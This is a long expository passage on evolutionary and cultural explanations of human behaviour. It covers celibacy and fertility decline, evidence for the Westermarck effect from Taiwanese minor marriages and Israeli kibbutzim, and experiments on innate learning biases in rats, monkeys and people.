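Qirko and Micheletti disagree most directly about who benefits. Qirko writes that a Buddhist monk's relatives typically gain very little materially. Gifts he receives go to the order when he dies or leaves, and his clothing, ordination and ritual meals often cost his family more than they save by not feeding him. In Gansu, families pay monks for rituals, and monks may accept food and money. However, the effect that Micheletti and colleagues propose doesn't depend on income or gifts, because the monk's brothers benefit as soon as he gives up his share of the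 inheritance. The two accounts may also answer different questions, since parents' interests could explain why a young boy enters a monastery, and the imitation family could help explain why he stays as an adult.

### Whether celibates keep the vow

All of this assumes that celibates have no children. The usual estimate of how many Catholic priests are celibate comes from Richard Sipe, a psychotherapist and former priest who studied the sexual behaviour of American clergy between 1960 and 1985. He concluded that about half were practising celibacy at any one time. According to the Australian university QUT, he estimated that 20% of priests were sexually involved with women, 15% with men, and another 8% were "experimenting".

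These numbers are rough. Sipe became interested in the subject through treating priests and their victims, and people who seek therapy are not a random sample. Some in the Church dismissed his evidence as anecdotal, according to the Catholic magazine America (2018). De Weger writes in *Unchaste Celibates* (2022) that nobody knows the true share, although he uses Sipe's estimate.

Even if Sipe was right, a priest who has an affair and uses contraception still has no children. Earlier clergy often did have children. In fourteenth-century Catalonia, two centuries after the Church had banned priests from marrying, many parish priests lived with women in unions much like marriage and raised families. A historian who counted every ordained man there as childless would overestimate how much the vow lowered fitness. Qirko cites a report that Buddhist monks in Burma in the 1960s kept strictly to celibacy,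 so we can't assume the Catholic figures apply to other orders.

### How far birth rates have fallen

Few people are celibate for life, but most people now live in countries where families are small. Demographers measure family size with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

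A population where few children die needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and the world as a whole needs about 2.2. In August 2026, economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that the world had probably fallen below its replacement level for the first time. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* contrasts this with the UN's central projection, in which that happens in about two decades. The economists expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists warn against insisting on an exact year for the fall below replacement, since the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman.

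Some national rates are far lower. Thailand's was 0.87 in 2025, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, which also describes especially fast falls in poorer countries in Asia and Latin America. Singapore's was also 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 ten years earlier, according to АПН's Russian news report *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026).

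A low national fertility rate doesn't by itself show that small families lower genetic fitness. If crowding or expensive housing would have ruined a third child's prospects, parents who stopped at two may have left as many descendants as they could. To find out, researchers have to compare people with few and many children in the same society and follow their descendants.

### Small families in Sweden

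Goodman, Koupil and Lawson made this comparison in 2012, using records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. They followed the families down to the great-grandchildren and measured how many descendants there were and how well they did in society.

The descendants of people with few children did better socially and economically. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off, which makes sense if wealthy parents have more to divide. But people who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and the higher status of the smaller families never made up for having fewer children.

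This matters for the most popular explanation of small families, that parents have fewer children so they can invest more in each. Where good jobs require long education, each child costs more to bring up to a given standard, so parents have fewer. The Swedish results support this as an account of what parents are trying to do, but they contradict the further suggestion by some evolutionary researchers that the investment leads to more descendants after a few generations. A couple who have two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each child has twice as many children as it otherwise would, and nothing like that happened. Sweden was rich, with low child mortality and a welfare state, so large families there rarely lost children to poverty. The result could be different in a poorer place.

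So in Sweden small families did lower genetic fitness. That still leaves the question of why people wanted them.

### Why people have fewer children

One cultural explanation for small families is that people copy those who are successful, as Boyd and Richerson describe. Teachers, officials and managers have usually spent years studying and working at an age when others were having children, so people who copy their way of life tend to copy their small families too. This fits the evidence that in many countries educated city-dwellers had small families before the rest of the population did. But the order would be the same if educated people were just the first to face high costs per child.

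Lesley Newson and colleagues proposed in 2005 that birth rates fall mainly because people come to talk less with relatives and more with others. In a village, most of a young woman's conversations are with relatives, who have a genetic interest in her having children and tend to encourage it. When people move to towns, attend school and work for wages, they spend more of their social lives with friends and colleagues, who gain no genetic fitness from her children. As people hear less encouragement from relatives, the family size they consider proper gradually falls over generations. In a later role-playing experiment, Newson's team found that women who gave advice as a mother were more in favour of having children than those who gave it as a friend. This explanation can account for birth rates that keep falling long after a country has become rich. It is hard to test on whole populations,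 because the share of relatives in people's lives falls at the same time as schooling, incomes and city living rise.

The remaining explanation, the mismatch that Irons favoured, requires only contraception, not a harmful norm. But contraceptive technology can't fully explain the decline in fertility, because French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill or the rubber condom. Couples used withdrawal and abstinence, which are less pleasant and take some determination, so they must have wanted fewer children enough to put up with them. A defender of mismatch can answer that people evolved to want status or well-provided children, and that these motives now lead to fewer descendants.

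These explanations can all be partly right. National statistics can hardly separate them, because incomes, schooling, city living and contraceptive use tend to rise together. Places where one influence arrived without the others help to tell the explanations apart.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Television in Brazil comes close. A 2012 study by La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea used the spread of Rede Globo, the network that made most of the country's very popular soap operas. Its signal reached different areas in different years between the 1960s and the 1990s. In 115 of the soap operas, 72% of the main female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had only one, when the average Brazilian woman had between two and six.

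When an area began to receive Globo, the chance that a woman there would give birth in a given year fell by about 5% compared with similar women elsewhere. The drop was largest among poorer women and those in the middle or late childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no comparable effect on births, which suggests that television did not lower them simply by keeping people up in the evenings. Viewers were also clearly paying attention to the soap opera characters and copying something from them, since parents gave babies the characters' names. In areas with the signal, the twenty most popular baby names included that of a leading character from that year's programmes about a third of the time, compared with less than a tenth elsewhere.

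Globo neither paid people to have fewer children nor handed out contraceptives, so the study is good evidence that people can learn from strangers to have smaller families. The soap operas' effect was modest, though, since a 5% reduction accounts for little of the fall in Brazil's fertility rate from about 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The soap operas also did not have to overcome a strong drive. Women who already had several children may have welcomed the idea that it was normal to stop.

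### Whether high-fertility groups will reverse the decline

If small families leave fewer descendants, people who want large families should make up a growing share of each generation. Their children may inherit the preference, through genes or upbringing. If they do, the decline in fertility should eventually reverse. The usual example is the Amish, a Christian farming group in North America. They grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, almost entirely by having large families and keeping most of their children in the community.

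An imaginary population of 100 people shows how this could work. One of them belongs to a group whose women have four children each, and 15% of the group's children leave it. Women outside the group, including those who left it, have an average of 1.5 children, below the 2.1 needed to replace the population.

| Generations from now | Population | Share in the high-fertility group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
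| 1 | 73 | 2% |
| 3 | 42 | 10% |
| 5 | 33 | 34% |
| 7 | 48 | 61% |

The population shrinks by two-thirds over five generations, or roughly 150 years, and then grows again. But the recovery depends on the group continuing to have enough children and keep enough of them. If its women have four children each, at least 53% of those children must stay, or the group will shrink like the rest of the population. If it keeps losing 15% of its children, its women need to have about 2.5 each.

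Those who expect the decline in fertility to reverse argue that contraception has changed what selection acts on. When sex reliably led to children, people had them even if they didn't particularly want any. Now people who don't want children mostly don't have them, so any inherited wish for children should become more common. Collins and Page calculated in 2019 that accounting for the inheritance of fertility raises long-term population forecasts and makes it unlikely that world population will soon stabilise.

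In a 2022 reply to such arguments, Arenberg and colleagues wrote that inheritance is not enough to keep a population growing. The number of children people have only loosely resembles the number their parents had. Groups with high fertility by today's standards may also fall below replacement as their own rates decline, and would then shrink even if they had more children than their neighbours in every generation.

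In a 2014 model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, fertility can recover or stay low depending on how quickly new low-fertility ways of life appear. People in the model take up ways of life partly from their parents and partly from others. If only one low-fertility way of life spreads, the families that resist it multiply and the birth rate recovers. If new ones keep appearing quickly, fertility can stay low, because each can draw in people whose parents resisted the last. An Amish teenager who can turn down television, for example, may still take up a later low-fertility way of life.

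Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and territories, and no sign of levelling off in any. This is evidence against a reversal in the next few decades, but it is little evidence about the next two centuries, because in the example above the high-fertility group is still only a tenth of the population after three generations, and the total is still falling.

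## Measuring desire as well as obedience: marriages between people raised together

Birth rates can also show how much a husband and wife want each other. This is useful where custom determines whom people marry, because a wedding shows only that the couple obeyed. Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in Taiwan raised a son together with the girl who would become his wife. These couples married as their parents intended, but they had fewer children, more divorces and more affairs than couples who had met as strangers. Many researchers conclude that growing up together triggered an innate reluctance that the custom could not remove.

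### Westermarck's hypothesis

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to having sex with each other. Brothers and sisters usually grow up together, so the aversion would stop them from having children together. Such children are at greater risk of early death and inherited disease. Researchers now call this aversion the Westermarck effect. It depends on a shared childhood and not on kinship, so it should also appear between unrelated children who grow up in one home.

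Westermarck thought this aversion also explained why nearly every society forbids incest. Sigmund Freud and the anthropologist James Frazer disagreed. Frazer, as quoted in Time, argued that the law forbids people only what "their instincts incline them to do", so there would be no need to ban incest if nobody wanted it. Freud believed that a child's first sexual choice is normally a family member, and that adults who express disgust at incest are hiding the wish from themselves. Most social scientists rejected Westermarck's hypothesis until the 1960s.

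Frazer's objection is mainly a problem for Westermarck's account of the taboo. A society may ban something that only a few of its members want to do. Durham criticizes the same account on different grounds. He observes that some aversions never lead to taboos, so the step from disgust to prohibition needs its own evidence (reported in Read 2014, *Incest Taboos and Kinship*). But neither argument is evidence about whether the aversion exists. To test that, we need people who grew up together and face no taboo against sex or marriage with each other, and ideally a norm that requires them to marry.

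### Minor marriages in Taiwan

Taiwanese families had two main ways to find a wife for a son, as the anthropologist Arthur Wolf explains in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*. In a major marriage, they waited until he was grown and chose a young woman whom he usually first met on the wedding day. In a minor marriage, they adopted or bought a little girl, often a baby, and raised her as their future daughter-in-law. A woman who had a son and then a daughter would commonly give the daughter away and raise a future wife for her son instead. When Wolf began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had married this way.

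From 1905, Taiwan's Japanese colonial government required the heads of households and villages to report births, deaths, marriages and divorces to the police within ten days. Wolf used these unusually good records to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. When the husband's family had adopted the wife at an early age, the couple's fertility was 40% lower than in major marriages, and they were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also collected interviews about the extramarital relations of 551 women. According to relatives and neighbours, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have affairs as women who had married a stranger.

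The last two results need some caution. Divorce carried such a stigma that it remained uncommon even in minor marriages. The figures on affairs depend on gossip, and neighbours may have been more willing to believe bad things about women in a low-status marriage. But the husbands' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Shapiro (2013) notes that men in minor marriages visited prostitutes more often than other men, even though they were usually poorer, so they had not simply lost interest in sex.

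The low birth rate is especially informative because these families badly wanted sons and grandsons. Wolf doubts that the wives could have caused it alone, since they had very little power against a husband and his parents, and he infers that the husbands were reluctant too. In *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction* (1970), he had already concluded that Frazer was wrong to think the incest taboo forbids what men feel inclined to do.

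The data are good evidence that the couples desired each other less, but not that they felt the aversion Westermarck proposed. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average. Unless other men fathered most of these children, the couples must have kept some sexual interest in each other.

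### Ruling out poverty, ill treatment and low status

Minor marriages differed from major ones in several other ways. They had lower status and less ceremony, and the girls had lost their own parents and might suffer harsh treatment in their new home. Any of this could make for an unhappy marriage. Wolf's best answer is to leave major marriages out and compare minor marriages with each other, according to how old the girl was when she first met her future husband:

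| Wife's age when they first met | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Divorces per 1,000 years of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 13 |
| 1 to 2 | 202 | 12 |
| 3 to 5 | 230 | 11 |
| 6 to 9 | 249 | 6 |
| 10 to 14 | 268 | 5 |

These figures combine Wolf's results for single years of age. He reports divorces only within an index that subtracts five births for each divorce, so the last column reverses that subtraction. Wolf meant the index to estimate how many births there would have been without divorce, and Read objects that he should therefore have added the missing births. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the two separate columns, which both show less successful marriages when the girl arrived younger.

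Every woman in the table had the low-status kind of wedding, so low status can't explain the differences between the rows. The shock of adoption can't explain them either, because it should be worse for an eight-year-old who knows her parents than for a newborn. Poverty could explain them only if the families that took in babies were poorer than those that took in older girls. Wolf found that rich and poor families gave away daughters equally often. *Mother and Child Disunion*, in Science News, reports that by the age of 15, other families had adopted about two-thirds of both the 2,862 girls born into especially poor families and the 467 born into well-off ones. But these figures describe the families that gave up girls, not those that raised them.

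Ill treatment is harder to exclude, because a girl who arrived as a baby had to endure it for longer. Girls who arrived before their first birthday all spent their whole childhood in the house, so it helps to compare only them. Among these couples, the husband's age when the girl arrived made little difference to the birth rate if he was under eight. If he was exactly eight, the rate jumped from about 185 to 238. Wolf attributes this to a boy of that age already being at school and not playing with the baby. A cruel mother-in-law would not explain the jump. But the rate fell to 169 for husbands who were eleven when the girl arrived and 151 for those who were twelve, figures Wolf disregards because they come from few marriages. For all husbands aged eight to twelve, the rate was about 209, which is still higher than 185 but a much smaller increase.

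About 5% of the wives in minor marriages were already in the house when their husband was born. These couples also had few children, and the number didn't rise with the wife's age. Wolf concludes that the age of the younger partner matters most, whether that is the husband or the wife. Rantala and Marcinkowska (2011), in *The role of sexual imprinting and the Westermarck effect in mate choice*, mention a later reanalysis by the psychologist Debra Lieberman that reached the same conclusion. The first three years are especially important, which suggests a sensitive period, though Wolf found some effect when couples met at any age under ten. He doesn't know what causes the effect, but one possibility he considers is that babies nursed by the same woman come to smell alike.

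The most interesting alternative, from Read, is that the couple may have felt they were breaking the ordinary taboo on incest. They grew up as brother and sister, and apparently learned that they were not siblings only around the time they had to start sleeping together. Read supports this with the divorce rates of couples in which the girl arrived as a baby. The rate was steady if the boy was three or younger when she arrived, and above that age it was lower the older he had been. Read suggests that the older the boy was, the more likely he was to remember her arrival and so to know that she was not his sister.

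His argument fits the divorces better than the births. A boy of six or seven would usually remember a baby joining the family, yet couples in which the boy had been that old had no more children than those in which he had been one or two. A girl who arrived at four or five would often remember her first home, but such couples still had fewer children than those who met after the age of ten. So a mistaken belief that they were siblings is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The couples could still have learned to treat each other as siblings while knowing the truth. In that case, the marriages would show a conflict between two norms, one about incest and one about obeying parents, rather than between a norm and an innate aversion.

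### Peer groups in the kibbutzim

Most kibbutzim, which are rural communes in Israel, raised children in groups with others of about their own age until the 1980s. The children ate, studied, bathed and slept in a communal house, and saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon. If living together is enough to produce the Westermarck effect, members of a group should have felt little sexual attraction to each other.

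In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher published a study of 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. Some accounts of it say that people raised together never married, while others mention 14 marriages within peer groups. Shor and Simchai explain that 14 couples came from the same peer group, but none of these couples had spent all of their first six years together. Shepher inferred that the aversion is complete by the age of six, but he chose that age to fit his results, and Wolf's figures suggest that meeting later can also have an effect.

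Fourteen marriages are about 0.5% of the total, whereas Shepher expected about 4% in small groups. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these people did military service after leaving school and met many other potential partners there. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) cites a reanalysis by Hartung, who found that the number of marriages was close to what one would expect given the other partners available.

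Shepher also believed that kibbutz parents favoured marriages within the group, which would mean that social pressure could not explain why there were so few. His only evidence was a joke by the parent of a boy found in a girl's bed. Several earlier researchers had reported that teachers, parents and the children themselves discouraged romance between peers. If they were right, the norm and the supposed aversion both discouraged these marriages, and we can't separate their effects using the marriage figures.

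Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 men and women from 22 kibbutzim about what they had felt toward the peers they grew up with. Each had spent at least their first six years with the same group. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one of these peers, and a fifth remembered moderate attraction. Most of the rest had been indifferent, and only two, both women, described aversion. Attraction was much more common among the men (24 of 32) than among the women (8 of 28), many of whom had considered boys their own age immature.

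Only three of the 60 reported consensual intercourse with a peer. Half mentioned not wanting to harm the group as a reason they weren't attracted to peers or didn't act on any attraction they felt. Some had also met with disapproval. When one woman in her twenties had a relationship with a former classmate, other people from kibbutzim asked her whether it was incest.

The interviews have their own weaknesses. Shor and Simchai found participants partly through personal acquaintance, and some were recalling feelings from half a century earlier. Rantala and Marcinkowska suspect that participants may have exaggerated their attraction to please the interviewer. Shor and Simchai reply that people were more likely to hide such feelings, because the kibbutz had disapproved of them. More seriously, the study did not systematically compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders. Several participants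 said they had been less attracted to their peers, which is what a weak Westermarck effect would produce. In *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai accept that spending years together probably has some effect on attraction, and deny only that it creates aversion by itself.

Lieberman and Thalma Lobel came to a different conclusion after surveying 49 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. They asked each person how they would react to kissing or having sex with each opposite-sex member of their group. On a scale from −10 (strong aversion) to 10 (strong attraction), the men in their two samples averaged −2.05 and −1.39. Men also found the idea less appealing the longer they had lived with the woman. According to Shor, women found it more appealing the longer they had lived with the man.

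Shor argues that the two studies are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a man grew up with seven girls, and rates one of them 8 and the other six −3. His average is −1.4, so the survey would record mild aversion, while the interviewers would record attraction because he desired one of them. The interviews also concentrated on adolescence, while the survey asked adults, some of them probably married, how they felt now. The survey didn't include a comparison with outsiders either. Most people would feel no attraction to many of their colleagues, so a slightly negative average may be ordinary.

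Lieberman and Lobel also asked people to rank acts from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong). Sex between a brother and sister averaged 3.76, and sex between two kibbutz classmates 8.86. Kibbutz children spent more time with their classmates than with their siblings, so time together can't explain this difference. Shor attributes it to the incest taboo. Lieberman has suggested elsewhere that children also recognise a sibling by seeing their mother care for it as a baby, which they wouldn't see with a classmate. Shor answers that kibbutz children can't have seen this very often with their siblings either, since they lived in communal houses. The kibbutz evidence therefore counts strongly against the claim that a shared childhood always prevents attraction, but it doesn't show whether a shared childhood weakens attraction.

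### Cousins and siblings who marry

In Lebanon, parents often want a man to marry the daughter of his father's brother. The two may have spent time in each other's homes since birth. Justine McCabe studied one Lebanese village in the 1970s and found that these couples had 23% fewer children than all other couples and were four times as likely to divorce. Inbreeding might reduce the number of children, but Rantala and Marcinkowska note that these couples also did worse than other first cousins, who are just as closely related but had not shared their childhood in the same way. Read is less convinced, because marriages of this kind are not generally troubled in other Arab societies. Moroccan research is also mixed. Cousins who had slept in the same room and met daily as children tended to dislike the idea of marrying each other, but Read counts the Moroccan men as evidence against the effect.

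Sometimes people rarely even enter the marriages their culture favors. The Karo Batak of Sumatra think a man should ideally marry his mother's brother's daughter, or a more distant cousin on the same side, yet only 4% of the marriages in one study were of this type. Many Karo say that such cousins are too much like siblings. *Karo Batak Cousin Marriage, Cosocialization, and the Westermarck Hypothesis* (Kushnick and Fessler, 2011) uses records of where couples live after marriage to estimate how many of these cousins grow up near each other. It estimates that 29% to 42% of the closer cousin pairs, and 13% to 20% of the more distant pairs, would have lived in the same village. Direct experience therefore can't account for most of the avoidance. But about two-thirds to three-quarters of people would have grown up near at least one such cousin. Kushnick and Fessler suggest that these people's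 reluctance gave rise to a general belief that cousins are like siblings, which others then learned. This would be another case of culture magnifying a bias that many individuals did not have.

Roman Egypt is the hardest case for Westermarck. Brothers and sisters regularly married there, and Read says there is no evidence that they felt any aversion. The historian Walter Scheidel suggests that large age differences may have weakened the effect. Read replies that this could explain only about half of the marriages, because in the other half the spouses were close in age. Historians also dispute whether all these couples were siblings by birth, since some of the husbands may have been sons-in-law whom the wife's parents had adopted. If so, those couples may not have grown up together. A lack of recorded aversion is also weak evidence about private feelings, since the marriage entries in Taiwan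 would not have shown any reluctance on their own either.

### Choosing what to measure

Taiwanese parents could make a couple marry, so the number of weddings mainly measured parental authority. Parents had much less control over what the couple did in private, so births, divorces and affairs were better evidence of desires the custom had not changed. Each measure can mislead by itself, since illness can reduce births, stigma can prevent divorce and neighbours can be wrong about affairs. But these problems can't as easily explain why all three measures differed in the direction Westermarck's hypothesis predicts.

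Few people raised together in the kibbutzim married each other, and Shepher mistakenly took this as a sign that they didn't want each other. More than half of those whom Shor and Simchai later interviewed had felt some attraction. These interviews were possible because people in the kibbutzim were fairly willing to talk about sex. People in Taiwan were not, so Wolf thought direct questions would be useless there and relied on the behaviour recorded in the registers and on what neighbours had noticed.

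## Finding the innate limits on what can be taught

The couples in Taiwan differed from their neighbours in too many ways for anyone to be certain that an innate aversion explains their low birth rate. Experiments suit this kind of question better, because the experimenter can teach two lessons in the same way and see which one the learner picks up more easily. If one is much easier, and nothing in the learner's past accounts for that, the learner probably has an innate bias. Psychologists use the term "prepared learning" for learning that is unusually fast or lasting because evolution has made the association easy to form.

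### Taste and illness, light and shock

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or an injection, and gave others an electric shock. Every rat had experienced the taste, light and noise together, so it could have learned to avoid any of them. But when Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet taste, and those that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise.

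*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) explains why it matters that Garcia and Koelling crossed two cues with two punishments. If they had used only illness, a critic could have said that rats simply notice tastes more than lights. If they had tested only taste, a critic could have said that illness is a worse punishment than shock. Neither explanation predicts that the cue rats learn to avoid more readily will switch when the punishment changes.

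Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalls that some reviewers thought it had too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Again, the rats learned to avoid the size when it was paired with shock and the taste when it was paired with illness.

The original experiment had no control groups, so some later criticism of it was fair. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that illness makes rats wary of any new taste for a while, and that a recent shock makes them wary of new lights and noises, even if the experimenter never pairs the two. To rule out this explanation, they gave each rat one trial in which either a light or a taste came before either illness or shock. The next day they gave each rat whichever of illness or shock it had not yet had. Four days later, the rats almost completely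 avoided a taste that had come before illness or a light that had come before shock. Rats given the other two pairings showed no detectable learning.

Adult rats might have learned from their own meals that food can make them ill. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested one-day-old pups, using the feel of cardboard instead of a light because the pups' eyes were still closed. The pups showed the same pattern as adults. This is good evidence for an innate bias, although it rests on fewer than a dozen fully crossed experiments, compared with about three thousand reports of taste aversion in general. The bias isn't absolute, since other researchers have used shock to teach rats to avoid a taste under different conditions.

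People learn taste aversions too. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. They were later less likely to choose that flavour than children who had not eaten it before such treatment. Knowing that the drug made them sick does not reliably prevent adult patients from developing such aversions.

### Fear of snakes and fear of flowers

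Martin Seligman proposed in the early 1970s that phobias work in a similar way. Many people fear snakes and few fear electrical sockets, although sockets probably hurt more people in a modern city. His preparedness hypothesis is that humans quickly learn to fear things that endangered their ancestors, because ancestors who learned such fears quickly were more likely to survive.

This is hard to test on adults, who have all heard frightening things about snakes. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) used laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. Such monkeys usually show little fear of snakes until they see another monkey react to one. Cook and Mineka filmed two frightened monkeys and edited the film so that the same grimaces and retreats seemed to be responses to either a toy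 snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two monkeys each watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks.

The researchers then put food behind the real objects. Monkeys that had watched the snake film hesitated to reach over a toy snake and showed signs of fear. Those that had watched the flower film reached over flowers about as readily as over wooden blocks. In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, one group watched a film of a monkey that was afraid of a toy crocodile and calm near a toy rabbit, and the other group watched the reverse. The first group became afraid of the crocodile, while the second group feared neither toy. Both films showed a crocodile and a frightened monkey, so the viewers seem to have learned to fear the crocodile only when the filmed monkey was afraid of it.

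Cook and Mineka had earlier used the same filmed objects as signals for food, and the monkeys learned about equally well from flowers and snakes, which suggests they were not simply ignoring the flowers. We still don't know which feature of a snake matters, since the toys did not move or smell. But the experiment shows that an innate bias can limit what one animal learns from another, not only what it learns from its own pain.

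### How strong the bias is in people

The evidence from humans is weaker. In the usual experiment, some people get a mild shock after seeing pictures of snakes or spiders, and others get one after seeing pictures of flowers or mushrooms. The shocks then stop, and the researchers measure how quickly people's response to the pictures fades, using the slight sweating that accompanies arousal. If the hypothesis is right, this fading, called extinction, should be slower for snakes and spiders.

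Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 such studies in 2018, found a statistically significant difference in only 10 of 27 tests, and concluded that the effect does not replicate well. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that such counts are misleading when the studies are small. After he corrected some entries, the count was 11 of 26, and the pattern of significant results suggested that selective publication could not explain them all. He estimated that the kind of animal or object shown accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in the response, or 1.2% excluding the research group that published the first positive results. A typical study, with 54 participants, would detect the smaller effect between 27% and 54% of the time, so we should expect mixed results even if the effect is real.

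The kind of punishment may also matter. According to PsychTable's summary of six experiments from 1986, Cook, Hodes and Lang found that learned responses to animals people commonly fear were slower to extinguish, but only when the punishment was felt on the skin rather than a loud noise. This resembles the result in rats, though Del Giudice lists the six experiments together as showing no significant difference.

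Del Giudice thinks the bias probably exists but may be too weak to explain phobias. In *Preparedness and phobias*, Davey discusses another possibility, that people come to these experiments with a general expectation of harm. Someone who has learned, perhaps from stories, to expect snakes to be dangerous will go on expecting a shock for longer. The monkeys had heard no stories, so their results are better evidence that a bias can be innate, but the human studies are more useful for judging how much it affects people.

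### Trained animals that drifted back to instinct

The experiments described so far concern what an animal learns to avoid. Innate responses can also disrupt behaviour it has already learned for a reward. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows and advertisements. They usually succeeded, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a series of failures.

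They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each portion of food. The pigs did this quickly at first, but after some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead, as raccoons do with food such as crayfish. Chickens had to peck a capsule off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged it into the cage and hammered it on the floor.

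The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Learned behaviour gradually gives way to the species' instinctive behaviour, even when that delays or prevents the reward. Rooting took more effort than carrying, so the pigs weren't just lazy. Making them hungrier made the problem worse, which suggests they didn't lack motivation either.

The reward training probably contributed to its own failure by teaching the pigs to associate the coins with food, which pigs root at. This would explain why the problem appeared only after training had gone well for some time, and why hunger made it worse. Anyone who had judged the training after two weeks would have concluded that rewards had overcome instinct.

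The report is a collection of anecdotes, without control groups or counts for most species. The Brelands also picked the cases because training broke down, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

### Holding still to win

An experiment with people produced a similar conflict under better control. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, showed 47 adults four abstract pictures, 60 times each. After each picture, a circle appeared on one side of the screen, and the participant could press the key for that side or do nothing. Pressing was the right choice for two of the pictures, and doing nothing was right for the other two. In each pair, one picture offered a chance to win £1 and the other a risk of losing £1. The right choice led to the better result 80% of the time, and the wrong choice 20% of the time. Participants had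 to work out the rules by trial and error.

Participants learned about equally well from wins and losses overall. But they were better at pressing to win than to avoid a loss, and better at holding still to avoid a loss than to win. Only 26 of the 47 learned all four rules well, which meant that for every picture they were right at least 60% of the time overall and 80% in the second half.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared several mathematical models of these choices. In the one that fitted best, the tendency to press is:

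*W*(press) = *Q*(press) + *b* + *πV*

*Q*(press) is the value of pressing that the person has learned from past results. The constant *b* is a general inclination to press. *V* is how good or bad the results after this picture have been, whatever the person did, and *π* is the strength of the innate bias, which psychologists call Pavlovian. The tendency to hold still is only its learned value, *Q*(hold). The larger the gap between the two tendencies, the more reliably the person makes the favoured choice.

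The last term makes success partly self-defeating. Someone who learns to hold still wins more often, so the picture becomes more attractive, which makes them want to press. Suppose that a win or loss counts as 4 units, *π* is 0.5, and there is no general inclination to press. Holding still to win then has a learned advantage of 2.4, because it pays off 80% of the time instead of 20%. But *V* settles at about 2.6, which adds 1.3 to the tendency to press and leaves an advantage of only 1.1. The formula gives these results once learning has settled:

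| Right choice | Correct without the innate bias | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 92% | 98% |
| Hold still to avoid a loss | 92% | 95% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 92% | 86% |
| Hold still to win | 92% | 75% |

If the person also has a general inclination to press of 0.8, the last figure falls to 61%.

Real people can do much worse. In *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent*, Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023) gave 114 people a shorter version online, twice, two weeks apart. In the first session, the median score for holding still to win was slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. It improved in the second, but a quarter of the participants were still right no more than 21% of the time. The best model of these data had a bias of fixed size that depended only on whether the picture was good or bad news, not on how good or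 bad.

The bias could in principle come from experience, since people usually have to act to get something. *Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* (Ereira, Pujol and colleagues, 2021) describes an older experiment that makes this less likely. Chicks could reach a food cart only by walking away from it, because it moved in the same direction as they did at twice the speed. They never learned to walk away.

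### Whether practice removes the bias

Ereira and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. Forty-two people played a version of the key-pressing game on three days in a row. Their general inclination to press weakened, but they still found it harder to hold still to win than to avoid a loss. Another 26 people played a sheepdog who chose between "chase" and "ignore", each of which required a key press. They showed the same bias at first, but it was gone by the third day. Their total score did not improve, because they got better at the two rules that opposed the bias and worse at the two that agreed with it.

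Practice had a larger effect in a game about repairing robots. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), 103 people played it up to four times in a month, and most ended up with nearly perfect scores. This game was easier in one respect, because a coloured light showed players whether they could win or lose points. When the researchers used three times as many kinds of robot and showed each one fewer times, practice helped much less. This suggests the first group had mainly learned how the game worked. A person who knows that holding still is sometimes right can look for those cases while still feeling the urge to press.

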